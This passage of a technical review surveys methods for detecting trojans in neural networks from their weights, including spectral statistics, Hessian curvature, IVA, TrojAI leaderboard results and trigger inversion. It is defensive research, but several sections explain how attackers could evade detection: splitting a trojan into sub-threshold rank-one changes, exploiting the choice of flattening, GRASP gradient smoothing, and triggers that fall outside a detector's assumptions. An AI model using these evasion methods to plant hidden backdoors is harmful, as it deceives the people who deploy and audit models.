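| Stable rank | See below | 1.11 | 2 |
| Spectral entropy | See below | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The L1 and Frobenius norms are the same for both matrices because they ignore signs. The spectral features differ because $A$ stretches one direction three times as much as the other, while $C$ stretches every direction equally. Stable rank and spectral entropy both measure how evenly a matrix divides its squared norm among directions. With singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, they are

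$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}{\sigma_1^2},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\quad\text{with}\quad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

(Reese and colleagues write the denominator of the stable rank as the squared "L2 norm", which they define by the same sum as the Frobenius norm. Taken literally, this would make the stable rank 1 for every matrix.) If a trojan makes a layer respond strongly to one particular direction, the largest singular value should rise and both measures should fall. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) applies spectral entropy and a size-adjusted Frobenius norm to the weight updates of fine-tuned language models, to test whether a trojan concentrates an update in a few directions or only makes it larger.

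The ICSI team computes global features, which summarise a whole layer, and local features, which summarise a single channel. Reese and colleagues report that local features often capture important differences between clean and trojaned networks, but local features are far more numerous. A ResNet-18 has 21 convolutional and fully connected layers and 4,800 convolutional channels, so the eight basic statistics give 168 global features or 38,400 local ones.

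Local features are also affected by neuron permutation, so a classifier cannot usefully compare them between networks unless the channels are first sorted or summarised. The exceptions are the colour channels of the input image and the rows of the final layer, because the task fixes their order. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) makes use of this fixed order. Its features for each class include the mean, standard deviation, L1 norm and L2 norm of the final-layer row, and the row's average cosine distance from the other rows. This extends the row test of Fields and colleagues, which used only the mean.

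Networks with different architectures have different numbers of layers, so their lists differ in length. The simplest solution is to train a separate detector for each architecture. A third TrojAI team, from the research institute SRI International, instead described every layer by 100-bin histograms of its weights and singular values and used a classifier that ignored the order of the layers. Reese and colleagues suspect that this method lost too much information, both by ignoring the order and by using histograms. On small networks that detect malware in PDF files, SRI replaced the histograms with features learned directly from the weights, and the AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.80. The learned features needed too much memory for larger networks, since ten layers of 1000×1000 weights did not fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics processor.

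### Training a classifier on the list

The ICSI team passes its features to a random forest or a gradient boosting machine, both of which combine many decision trees. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the largest singular value of layer 7 exceeds 0.66. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the networks and features, then averages the trees' predictions. Gradient boosting builds the trees in sequence and fits each new tree to the remaining errors. Trees suit this task because they can combine features measured on very different scales. For example, a tree can flag a large singular value only in a layer whose norm is ordinary.

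Some features may separate the clean and trojaned training networks by accident. In a collection of six clean and six trojaned networks, a meaningless feature has a 2 in 924 chance of separating the two groups perfectly at some threshold. Among 1,000 independent meaningless features, about two would do so, and a tree could split on one of them as readily as on a real signal. With 288 training networks, a perfect accidental split is practically impossible, but weaker accidental patterns still occur.

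Feature extraction is usually fast. The ICSI pipeline processed most of the TrojAI collections that Reese and colleagues report on in 9 to 50 minutes each. The exception, a collection of object detectors, took about 34 hours because the team extracted many more features and computed singular values for a large number of weight arrays. The pipeline's AUC on hidden networks ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 across seven rounds.

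### Flattening a convolution

The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array, indexed by output channel, input channel and the two coordinates of the filter. Singular values are defined for matrices, so one has to flatten the array into a matrix before computing a spectrum. Flattening only rearranges the weights, so the mean, variance, histogram and Frobenius norm stay the same, but the singular values depend on which weights share a row.

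Consider a layer with two input channels, two output channels and filters that are one pixel high and two pixels wide. The first output channel copies the left pixel of the first input channel, and the second output channel copies the right pixel of the same input channel. Two of the eight weights are therefore 1 and the rest are 0. Flattening the array with one row for each output channel gives $M_{\text{out}}$, and flattening it with one row for each input channel gives $M_{\text{in}}$:

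$$M_{\text{out}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{\text{in}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The singular values of $M_{\text{out}}$ are 1 and 1, while those of $M_{\text{in}}$ are 1.41 and 0. The stable rank is therefore 2 for $M_{\text{out}}$ and 1 for $M_{\text{in}}$, although both matrices describe the same layer.

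A convolution applies its filters at every position in the image, so neither matrix represents the layer's full operation. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) shows how to compute the singular values of the full operation exactly, assuming that the filters wrap around at the edges. A Fourier transform of the filters splits the layer into one small matrix for each spatial frequency, and the layer's singular values are the singular values of all these matrices. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels, applied to a 32×32 grid, has 65,536 singular values, whereas the flattened matrix has only 64. Sedghi and colleagues warn that the largest singular value of the flattened matrix often differs substantially from that of the convolution. In the example above, the layer outputs two copies of one input channel, so its largest singular value is 1.41, which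 happens to match that of $M_{\text{in}}$ but not that of $M_{\text{out}}$.

A trained detector can work with either arrangement of the flattened weights, as long as it uses the same one for every network. A threshold learned with one arrangement is meaningless for the other, and results from papers that use different arrangements are not comparable.

### Why a spectrum can reveal what a norm misses

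A 1000×1000 layer whose weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 has a Frobenius norm of about 10 and a largest singular value of about 0.63. About the simplest trojan an attacker could add to this layer is a rank-one matrix $\theta uv^{\mathsf T}$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1. The layer would then respond to the input pattern $v$ by also adding the pattern $u$ to its output, with a strength set by $\theta$.

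Let $\theta$ be 0.5, and let both patterns be spread over all the neurons with mixed signs. A typical weight then changes by about 0.0005, a twentieth of the standard deviation, so no individual weight looks odd. The Frobenius norm rises from 10 to $\sqrt{100+0.25}$, an increase of about 0.1%, while the largest singular value rises from 0.63 to 0.70, an increase of 11%. The singular value rises more because the random weights' squared norm of 100 is spread over 1,000 directions, with at most about 0.4 in any one, whereas the trojan's squared norm of 0.25 is all in one direction.

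Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved the general result. For a large $n\times n$ matrix of independent normal entries with standard deviation $s$, adding a rank-one matrix of strength $\theta$ gives a largest singular value of

$$\sigma_1\approx\begin{cases}\theta+\dfrac{ns^2}{\theta}&\text{if }\theta>s\sqrt n\\[6pt]2s\sqrt n&\text{if }\theta\le s\sqrt n\end{cases}$$

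In the example, the threshold $s\sqrt n$ is 0.316. A strength of 0.5 is above it and gives a largest singular value of $0.5+0.1/0.5=0.70$. A strength of 0.2 is below it, so the largest singular value stays at 0.63, the same as without the change. In the limit of large matrices, the change disappears completely from the top of the spectrum at the threshold, rather than becoming gradually harder to find as it weakens.

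The same threshold applies to the singular vectors, the directions that the matrix stretches by the singular values. At a strength of 0.5, the squared cosine between the top input direction and the attacker's pattern $v$ is about 0.6, so an analyst could recover a rough version of the pattern that this layer responds to. Below the threshold, the cosine falls to zero.

The next table compares several changes to the random layer. "Spread" means that the patterns $u$ and $v$ involve all the neurons.

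| Change to the random layer | Largest weight | Kurtosis | Frobenius norm | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 3.0 | 10.000 | 0.63 |
| One weight increased by 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 10.012 | 0.70 |
| Spread rank-one change, strength 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 10.012 | 0.70 |
| Spread rank-one change, strength 0.2 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 10.002 | 0.63 |
| Four spread changes in perpendicular directions, strength 0.25 each | 0.05 | 3.0 | 10.012 | 0.63 |

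Increasing a single weight is also a rank-one change, and it shows up in the maximum and kurtosis of the weights. A rank-one change of the same strength spread over a million weights does not show up in those statistics, but it does in the spectrum. This is a reason to give a classifier both weight statistics and spectral features.

The last row shows how an attacker could avoid a spectral test. Four changes of strength 0.25 have the same total squared norm as one change of strength 0.5, but each is below the threshold. Only the Frobenius norm shifts, and a 0.13% difference in weight scale between two training runs would shift it as much, so it is useless in practice. The example does not show whether a working trojan can be divided this way without losing its effect on the output.

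The choice of flattening can also determine whether a change exceeds the threshold. For a rectangular matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, the threshold is $s(nm)^{1/4}$, which is the same for every flattening of a given layer because the total number of weights is fixed. The strength of the change, however, can vary with the flattening. In the small convolution above, one flattening gave one singular value of 1.41, and the other gave two of 1. Likewise, in a layer with a million weights and the same standard deviation, a change of strength 0.4 under one flattening could become two changes of 0.28 under another. The threshold for that layer is 0.316, so the change would be above it in the first flattening and below it in the second.

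### Clean networks have outliers too

The random matrix in the example stands for a layer that has learned nothing except the trojan. Real layers have also learned their ordinary task, which produces large singular values too. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on CIFAR-10. Before training, the spectrum of the second hidden layer matched the prediction for a random matrix. After training, most of it still did, but several singular values were larger than any in the random control. The singular vectors of the largest values no longer looked random, which suggests that they held much of what the network had learned. An outlying singular value is therefore suspicious only when clean networks of the same kind do not have one like it.

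The number of outliers in a clean network depends on its training. Thamm and colleagues varied a setting that controls how far the weights move from their starting values, and found that more movement produced more large singular values. With very little movement, the spectrum of the second hidden layer stayed almost exactly random, although the network still reached 50.4% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary one. Restoring that layer's initial weights reduced the accuracy to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something useful that did not appear in its spectrum, much like the trojan of strength 0.2 in the example. To remove the random background, Thamm and colleagues suggest subtracting the initial weights and analysing the difference.

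A popular summary of a spectrum is the exponent of a power law fitted to its upper tail. A power law was a statistically acceptable fit for only two of the eight spectra tested, so the exponent is a rough description at best. A classifier could still use it, but there is little reason to expect it to mean the same thing in different networks.

In transformers, the outliers also vary between matrices within a network. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) reports large outliers late in training in the "value" matrices, which determine what information attention passes on, while the matrices that process attention's output stay closer to random. A detector that pooled the two kinds of matrix would mix very different baselines.

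The baseline therefore has to match the architecture, the type of matrix and the training recipe. Even a change of learning rate can matter. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual rate set off false alarms until the researchers rescaled the weight changes. Reese and colleagues add that compressing a network after training, by removing weights (pruning) or storing them at lower precision, can imitate or hide the statistical pattern of a trojan. Pruning, for instance, sets many weights to zero, which puts a spike in the weight histogram of a clean network. If the makers of a test collection trained or compressed its trojaned networks differently from its clean ones, the same features would separate the two groups without detecting any trojan.

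### Curvature of the loss

Reese and colleagues also list Hessian spectra among the features for weight analysis. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights:

$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}$$

The eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions of weight space. If the loss is $50w_1^2+0.5w_2^2$, the eigenvalues are 100 and 1. Moving 0.1 away from the minimum then raises the loss by 0.5 in the first direction and by 0.005 in the second. The second direction is "flat" because the weights can change along it with little effect on the loss. A trojan might change the curvature even if the weights look ordinary.

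A network with 11 million weights has a Hessian with about 120 trillion entries, too many to store. Software such as *PyHessian* (2019) avoids building the full matrix by computing only its products with chosen vectors. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes the software's three measurements. The software finds the largest eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian until the vector lines up with the most sharply curved direction. It estimates the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, by averaging $\epsilon^{\mathsf T}H\epsilon$ over random vectors $\epsilon$. It approximates the distribution of all the eigenvalues with an algorithm called stochastic Lanczos quadrature.

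Each of these measurements needs labelled examples, because the loss is an average over them. A buyer who has only the weights cannot compute a Hessian spectrum, so this approach loses the main practical advantage of weight analysis, which is that it needs no data. The ICSI results that Reese and colleagues report use only features of the weights.

The choice of data also matters, because the defender's clean examples don't activate the trojan. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, argue that a trojan that leaves normal accuracy intact must lie mostly in the flat directions of the clean loss, because a change in a sharp direction would harm ordinary predictions. They checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the full Hessian. They trained the network on clean data, then added a trojan in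 a second stage. Subtracting the first set of weights from the second gave the exact change that produced the trojan.

Only 127 directions accounted for 90% of the total curvature. An example's gradient shows how the loss on that example depends on each weight. For clean examples, 90% of the gradients' squared length was in the 208 sharpest directions, compared with 1,605 directions for triggered examples. The weight change that added the trojan was also mostly in flat directions. The team tested one small network and one kind of trigger, and measured curvature on just 50 images of a single digit. Still, the results give a plausible reason why the largest eigenvalues, which describe only the sharpest directions, might reveal little about a trojan. Keenan and colleagues use the difference between clean and triggered gradients to flag suspicious inputs while a network is running, not to decide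 whether the network has a trojan.

*CLIBE* (2024) describes a way to make the curvature more informative. It perturbs some of a language classifier's weights to push the model towards a suspected target label, then measures the Hessian of the perturbed model. The Hessian's roughly 1.77 million eigenvalues were significantly smaller for trojaned models than for clean ones. This may be because a trojaned model already has a route to the target label, so the perturbation leads to a broad, flat region instead of a narrow one. The measurement also needs example texts and a separate search for each possible target label.

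Hessian features need a matched baseline as much as singular values do. *PyHessian* showed that removing the shortcut connections from a residual network changed all three measurements. Rescaling neurons also changes them. Rescaling a ReLU neuron by a factor of 10 divides the loss's curvature by 100 for each incoming weight and multiplies it by 100 for each outgoing weight.

### Independent vector analysis

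One can also let an algorithm derive the features from a collection of networks. Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, did this in four steps:

1. They multiplied each layer's weights by a random matrix to reduce them to 2,000 numbers, so that layers of every size had the same format. A network with $L$ layers became an $L\times2000$ matrix.
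2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of rows that vary most, to reduce the $L$ rows to a smaller number $N$ while keeping 90% of the variance.
3. They applied independent vector analysis (IVA) to all the networks together.
4. They trained a random forest on the results.

IVA extends a technique for separating mixed signals, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. It treats the reduced matrix $X^{[k]}$ of network $k$ as a mixture,

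$$X^{[k]}=A^{[k]}S^{[k]}$$

where the rows of $S^{[k]}$ are the "sources" and $A^{[k]}$ gives the proportions in which they are mixed. The algorithm looks for sources that are statistically independent of one another within a network but related to the corresponding sources in the other networks. Neuroscientists use it to compare recordings of brain activity. Since it analyses the networks jointly, checking a new one means running the decomposition again with that network included.

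For the first test, Hossain and Oates trained 450 digit classifiers with the same architecture, half of them trojaned. The trigger was a white 4×4 patch in the lower right corner, which made the network classify a 0 as a 9. It worked 99.92% of the time, and clean accuracy was almost the same in the two groups (98.85% with the trojan and 99.02% without). They trained the detector on 400 networks and tested it on 50. With four components, its AUC was 0.91, with a stated margin of error of 0.06. Replacing the random forest with a single decision tree lowered the AUC to 0.84. The best of four rival methods, which classifies networks by their responses to specially optimised images, scored 0.85 with a margin of 0.09, so the test does not clearly show which of the two is more accurate. The detector was more clearly ahead on speed, taking 145 seconds against 2,514.

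The second test used object detectors from TrojAI, 144 for training and 144 for testing. The detectors had two architectures, and the triggers made objects disappear or changed their labels. Hossain and Oates used the last 30 layers and ten components. Their method had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for Detector Cleanse, which was designed to detect triggered images at run time. It took 2,164 seconds, compared with 23,243 for Detector Cleanse.

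The object-detector result is stronger evidence than the digit result. In the digit test, every trojaned network was trained with the same patch in the same corner, the same source class and the same target class, so the random forest may have learned to recognize only that trojan. The networks' high clean accuracy also implies that they were trained on unaltered zeros as well as poisoned ones. If the poisoned copies were added to the dataset, they roughly doubled the number of training images labelled 9, and the random forest could have responded to the larger class.

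It is also unclear what information the method extracts. Reordering a layer's neurons changes its random projection completely, so most of the projected numbers are not comparable between networks trained from different random starts. However, a random projection roughly preserves the Euclidean length of a vector, and the length of a layer's weight vector is its Frobenius norm. IVA may therefore partly be recovering the layer norms indirectly. Training a random forest on those norms alone would show how much the decomposition adds.

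## Results on hidden test networks in TrojAI

A feature may separate the clean and trojaned networks in a training collection by accident, so detectors need to be tested on networks their designers have never seen. In TrojAI, each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program, and NIST ran it on withheld networks in a virtual machine without internet access. Reese and colleagues explain that the organisers withheld the networks, rather than sending them out unlabelled, because people could have examined them by hand and the organisers wanted an automatic test.

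### What withholding the networks prevents

Detectors that memorise their training networks do poorly on hidden ones. In the image-classification round of February 2021, three early submissions from one team did very well on the published networks but poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next submission did worse on the published networks but better on the hidden ones. Reese and colleagues found no sign that teams had fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. In three teams' entries to the same round, test scores were not noticeably better than holdout scores.

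Testing on hidden networks doesn't show whether a detector relies on artifacts of how the networks were generated, because the same scripts produce the published and the hidden networks. If those scripts trained trojaned networks for longer than clean ones, a detector that measured only the length of training would do well on both the published and the hidden sets. A high score therefore predicts performance on more networks from the same generator, but not on a network that someone else made with different data, software and triggers.

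The organisers did remove some artifacts. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, the documentation for round 13, describes "spurious" triggers, which appear in the training images of some clean networks without changing the correct answer. A detector therefore could not succeed in that round just by recognising that a network had been trained on images with coloured polygons.

### The ICSI team's scores

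The ICSI team applied its pipeline of weight statistics and decision trees to seven consecutive rounds. Reese and colleagues do not specify which networks produced the scores, but they were most likely those in the hidden test sets.

| Round | Task of the networks | AUC | Cross-entropy | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Detecting malware in PDF files | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| 13 | Detecting objects in images | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
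| 14 | Moving through a simulated world with lava | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| 15 | Answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| 16 | The lava task with a randomised world | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| 17 | Detecting malware in Android apps | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | Detecting botnet traffic | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

The best scores came mostly from small networks. The PDF classifiers had two to seven layers and received 135 numbers describing a file, such as its page count. To make a trojan, the organisers ranked these inputs by their importance to a clean network. In some of the harmless training files, they set between 3 and 30 of the top inputs to unusually common or unusually rare values, without changing the labels. The network learned to treat the pattern as a sign of a harmless file, so an attacker could disguise malware by adding it. NIST's *Trojan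 Detection Software Challenge* (2022) lists 120 networks in this round's holdout set, half of them trojaned. On this set, an AUC of 0.99 means the detector misorders about 36 of the 3,600 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network.

The design of the PDF round may have made detection easier. Each input has the same meaning in every network, so the first layer's weights are comparable across networks, at least on the input side. The triggers also came from the top of an importance ranking, so many trojaned networks probably shared some trigger inputs, and a detector could learn which inputs to check. An attacker who picked other inputs might evade it, but testing on the hidden networks would not reveal this weakness because their triggers came from the same procedure.

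The Android result is more surprising, because the organisers had tried to make that round difficult. When they tested existing detectors on their own networks beforehand, the best one, which used gradients, had an AUC of 0.87 overall and 0.62 against the hardest attack. The ICSI team then reached an AUC of 0.99 in the round using simple statistics.

The two low scores came from larger networks. Judging by the dates of the rounds, round 18 used ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which read the first 784 bytes of a network session as a 28×28 image. Round 13 used three object detector designs, including a transformer. But size cannot fully explain the low scores, because the pipeline reached 0.95 on the language networks of round 15.

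Variety probably mattered too. According to NIST, the trojans in round 13 could change an object's label, delete its box, move the box or add a new one. Some triggers worked only with a certain colour, texture, shape or position. If half of the 128 training networks had trojans, spread evenly over the three designs and four effects, a classifier would have seen about five examples of each combination. Linear classifiers trained on the raw weights, the method of Huster and colleagues, did even worse in this round, with scores close to chance.

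Small test sets make all these scores somewhat uncertain. Round 13 had 192 test networks. For an AUC of 0.75 on an evenly split set of that size, sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of about ±0.07. The difference between 0.75 and 0.99 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 0.75 and 0.72 is within that margin.

### Good rankings with bad probabilities

In round 18, the detector's cross-entropy was 0.97, which is worse than the 0.69 it would have got by always predicting a probability of 0.5. It still ranked most pairs of trojaned and clean networks correctly, with an AUC of 0.72. Reese and colleagues attribute the team's high cross-entropies to occasional, very confident mistakes.

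A few confident mistakes can raise a detector's average cross-entropy substantially while barely lowering its AUC. Suppose a detector examines 60 clean and 60 trojaned networks and gives one trojaned network a one-in-a-trillion probability of being trojaned. If it ranks all the others perfectly, its AUC is still 0.98, but the cross-entropy for that one network is 27.6, which adds 0.23 to the average over all 120. A random forest can easily make such a mistake, because it may give a probability of exactly 0 or 1 when all its trees agree.

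The round 15 results have the opposite problem, as the reported cross-entropy of 0.09 seems too low for the reported AUC of 0.95. With that AUC on an evenly split test set, the lowest possible cross-entropy is about 0.10, and a detector would need almost ideal probabilities to reach it. Rounding could be just enough to explain the difference, but one of the two numbers may be a misprint.

A good ranking helps a buyer who has a hundred networks and time to investigate the ten most suspicious. A buyer with only one network needs a probability or a threshold, and obtaining either requires labelled networks similar to the one being tested.

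### Classifiers that ignore neuron order

The SRI team also used weights, but built its classifiers so that reordering neurons could not affect their answers. The idea is easiest to see for a function of three numbers whose order should not matter. A general formula with constant, linear and quadratic terms has 13 coefficients. Requiring the same result for every order leaves four:

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=a+b\sum_i x_i+c\sum_i x_i^2+d\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2$$

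For a weight matrix, the rows and columns can be reordered separately, and the permitted terms are sums of products over all rows and columns. One of them is

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}X_{ik}X_{lk}X_{lj}X_{ij}$$

which equals the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. It is 82 for the toy matrix $A$ and 50 for $C$, although the two have the same Frobenius norm. SRI's classifier alternates ordinary trainable layers with layers that compute sums of this kind, then averages the results. It can therefore learn features similar to those of the spectrum, as well as others that nobody has named.

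In most rounds the team gave this design its layer histograms instead of the raw weights. The AUC was 0.98 in the first lava round, 0.88 on the object detectors of August 2022, 0.77 in a round that combined three language tasks, and 0.68 on image classifiers. In the PDF round, features learned from raw weights scored 0.80 against 0.67 for the histograms, which Reese and colleagues take as a sign that learned features can beat hand-made ones.

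The ICSI team's hand-made statistics reached 0.99 in the same round, which weakens that argument. SRI's learned features beat one particular set of histograms, in a classifier that also ignored the order of the layers. The comparison suggests that, with networks this small, recording which layer each statistic came from is more useful than learning the statistics.

SRI also tried histograms of gradients, which show how each weight would need to change to alter the network's answers on inputs carrying a suspected trigger. This raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.90 on the image classifiers and from 0.67 to 0.91 on the PDF networks. On the object detectors of round 13, the AUC was 0.51, no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues suggest that the suspected triggers may not have activated the trojans, or that such varied trojans left no consistent pattern. The team did better in that round with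 a method based on the network's behaviour instead of its weights. They counted how often the suspected triggers made the network mistake one class of object for another, which gave an AUC of 0.76.

### Comparison with trigger inversion

Reese and colleagues rate trigger inversion above weight analysis, especially for the larger networks of the later rounds. The table compares AUCs in the rounds where they report results for both weight features and methods they group under trigger inversion.

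| Round | ICSI weight statistics | SRI weight histograms | Best method listed under trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three language tasks, January 2022 | – | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | – | 0.93 |
| Lava world, July 2023 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Randomised lava world, August 2023 | 0.95 | – | 1.00 |
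| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |

Inversion is clearly ahead in the first four rounds, but three of those comparisons are with SRI's histograms, which also did far worse than the ICSI statistics on PDF malware. In two of those three rounds, Reese and colleagues report that linear classifiers on raw weights matched or beat the best inversion result. The strongest evidence for inversion comes from round 13, where it scored 0.93 and every weight-based method they list did much worse. The two lava results are not really evidence for inversion, because the method behind them measures how an agent's choices respond to small changes in ordinary observations and does not search for a trigger.

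*ODSCAN*, the system that scored 0.93 in round 13, illustrates how inversion works. It starts with a few clean images and picks pairs of classes that an attacker might have linked, such as "cat" and "dog". It places a patch near a cat and uses the network's gradients to adjust the patch repeatedly so that the network labels objects as dogs. After a few steps, it concentrates on the boxes where the network's confidence in "dog" has risen most. If the finished patch works often enough on test images, the system reports a trojan.

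Inversion takes much more computing than reading a list of statistics. Reese and colleagues report that older inversion methods needed an average of 50 hours for one object detector, although the limit in the August 2022 round was ten minutes. ODSCAN reduced this to a few hundred seconds. A trained weight classifier usually needs only seconds per network, but the ICSI pipeline took 34 hours for the 192 test networks in round 13. That is about 11 minutes per network, slightly more than the server's ten-minute limit and probably longer than ODSCAN took.

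Inversion needs example inputs, access to gradients and a good guess about the form of the trigger. Weight classification needs no inputs, but someone has to train a large collection of similar networks with known labels. A company that has bought one unusual network and has a few suitable images could attempt inversion but would have no similar networks to train a weight classifier on.

Inversion also benefited from knowledge of the competition. ODSCAN searches only for polygons, a shape that TrojAI's organisers often used for triggers. This helps it find the exact patch and excludes disturbances spread over the whole image. The assumption is reasonable for physical objects, but an attacker could exploit it by using a different kind of trigger. Inversion therefore depends on how the competition's networks were generated, as the weight classifiers do, although its assumptions are easier to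 see.

The main advantage of inversion is that an analyst can put the recovered patch on new images and watch the network fail, whereas a weight classifier gives only a probability. But a working patch doesn't prove that a network is trojaned. Clean object detectors also have patches that fool them more than half the time, and the patches that ODSCAN recovers from trojaned detectors often work only 50–70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore has to use the network's confidence as well to tell clean and trojaned detectors apart. Attackers can also make the search harder. A technique called GRASP trains the network so that its outputs change less sharply around triggered inputs, which weakens the gradients that the search follows.

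Because weight analysis and inversion have different weaknesses, the Perspecta team proposed screening many networks by their weights and using inversion to check only the suspicious ones. This would save computing time, but inversion would never check a trojaned network that the screen missed. In a round like the botnet one, where the ranking was poor, the screen would have to send a large share of the networks to inversion to avoid missing many trojans.

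### Two-part triggers in visual question answering

Members of the SRI team also tested weight features outside the competition's rounds. For *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) trained 840 networks that answer questions about photographs. Many had a trojan that was meant to activate only when two triggers appeared together. In one example, the network answered "wallet" to any question if the image had a small patch in the centre and the question began with the word "consider". To train such a trojan, the researchers poisoned 1% of the training data. A third of the poisoned examples had both triggers and the attacker's answer, and the rest had one trigger and the correct answer.

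The researchers then sorted the final-layer weights of each network into a 50-bin histogram and trained seven kinds of simple classifier on the histograms. They tested the classifiers by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back a fifth of the networks. For two-part triggers, the best classifier had an AUC of 0.54 when the patch was a plain colour and 0.60 when the researchers had optimised its pattern. For single triggers, the AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.61. Picking the best of seven classifiers tends to inflate the AUC, so true performance was probably even closer to chance.

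Walmer and colleagues' test is too narrow to support their conclusion that trojans had not significantly changed the weights. They examined only the final layer, and a histogram of the whole layer is a poor way to find one unusual row. They chose target answers outside the 1,000 most common, so the layer must have had more than 1,000 rows. Even a large change in the target row would have moved less than 0.1% of the weights in the histogram. A row-by-row test like Fields and colleagues' would have been more sensitive, although it might have failed for other reasons.

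Detection also varied widely between architectures, which the overall scores do not show. When the researchers analysed each of the ten architectures separately, AUCs ranged from 0.5 to 1.0. Detection worked consistently better on three families than on the others, and stayed at chance on two for every kind of trigger. Each of these comparisons used only 12 trojaned and 12 clean networks, so individual scores are unreliable. The consistency across triggers is more convincing, but the five trigger groups were not fully independent. Each used 120 of the collection's 240 clean networks, so the groups must have shared many of them.

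Trigger inversion worked much better on the same collection. *TIJO* (2023) describes a search for both parts of the trigger together. A separate object detector finds boxes in the image and turns each into a list of features, which these networks take as input instead of the pixels. The search therefore looks for a pattern in those features while trying different words in the question, and repeats this for every possible answer. Reese and colleagues report that it raised the AUC for two-part triggers from 0.6 to 0.92. The method assumes that the object detector is clean, as it was throughout this collection.

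## Controlled comparisons: alignment, reference networks and model size

The detectors on TrojAI's leaderboard differ in their features, classifiers and tuning all at once, so their scores do not show which choices matter. Huster and colleagues tested seven versions of one method on six rounds, and several pairs of versions differ in only one step. They also tested the method on networks from two other sources, so its results can be compared between networks trained from scratch and fine-tuned ones, and between familiar and unfamiliar triggers.

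### From weights to a prediction

The method compares networks weight by weight, so it needs a separate detector for each architecture. It leaves out any array whose size varies between networks, such as a final layer when the networks have different numbers of classes. For each architecture, it then works as follows:

1. Flatten each network into one long list of numbers, always in the same order.
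2. If the networks are fine-tuned copies of a known reference network, subtract the reference network's weights.
3. Divide each array by its standard deviation.
4. Keep the 25 most informative arrays. To find them, train a small classifier on each array alone, test it on training networks held back for the purpose, and repeat this with several splits.
5. Keep the 1,000 most informative weights in those arrays. To find them, use each weight by itself as a detector and see how far its AUC is from 0.5 in either direction.
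6. Fit a logistic regression to the 1,000 weights.

The logistic regression gives each selected weight $x_i$ a coefficient $a_i$ and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the network is trojaned:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1x_1+\dots+a_{1000}x_{1000}+b)}}$$

A penalty on large coefficients limits overfitting. Huster and colleagues tuned only the penalty's strength for each classifier, by repeatedly holding out a tenth of the training networks.

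Steps 2 and 3 together preserve the pattern of changes within an array but remove their overall size, which neither step does alone. Suppose fine-tuning changes two weights by 0.001 and −0.001 in one network, and by 0.003 and −0.003 in another. After subtraction and division by the standard deviation, both pairs become 1 and −1. Removing the size is useful if some networks trained for longer than others, but it also discards any real tendency of trojans to cause larger changes.

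Step 4 prevents large arrays from crowding out small ones. Huster and colleagues give the example of a language model with 20 million weights in its word-embedding array and 64 in a normalisation layer. The 64 may be more informative, but far more of the 20 million are likely to look informative by chance. With 50 clean and 50 trojaned training networks, about 1,000 out of ten million uninformative weights would have an AUC above 0.73 or below 0.27 by chance. Without step 4, step 5 could fill the list with such weights.

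### What each step contributes

The table shows the AUC on TrojAI's hidden test networks. The first row is the base version, which uses all six steps and does not sort the weights.

| Version | Round 10: objects | Round 11: images | Round 13: objects | Round 14: lava | Round 15: questions | Round 16: random lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| No reference | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
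| No selection of arrays | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Sorted | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Sorted, one scale for the whole network | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Sorted, no reference | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
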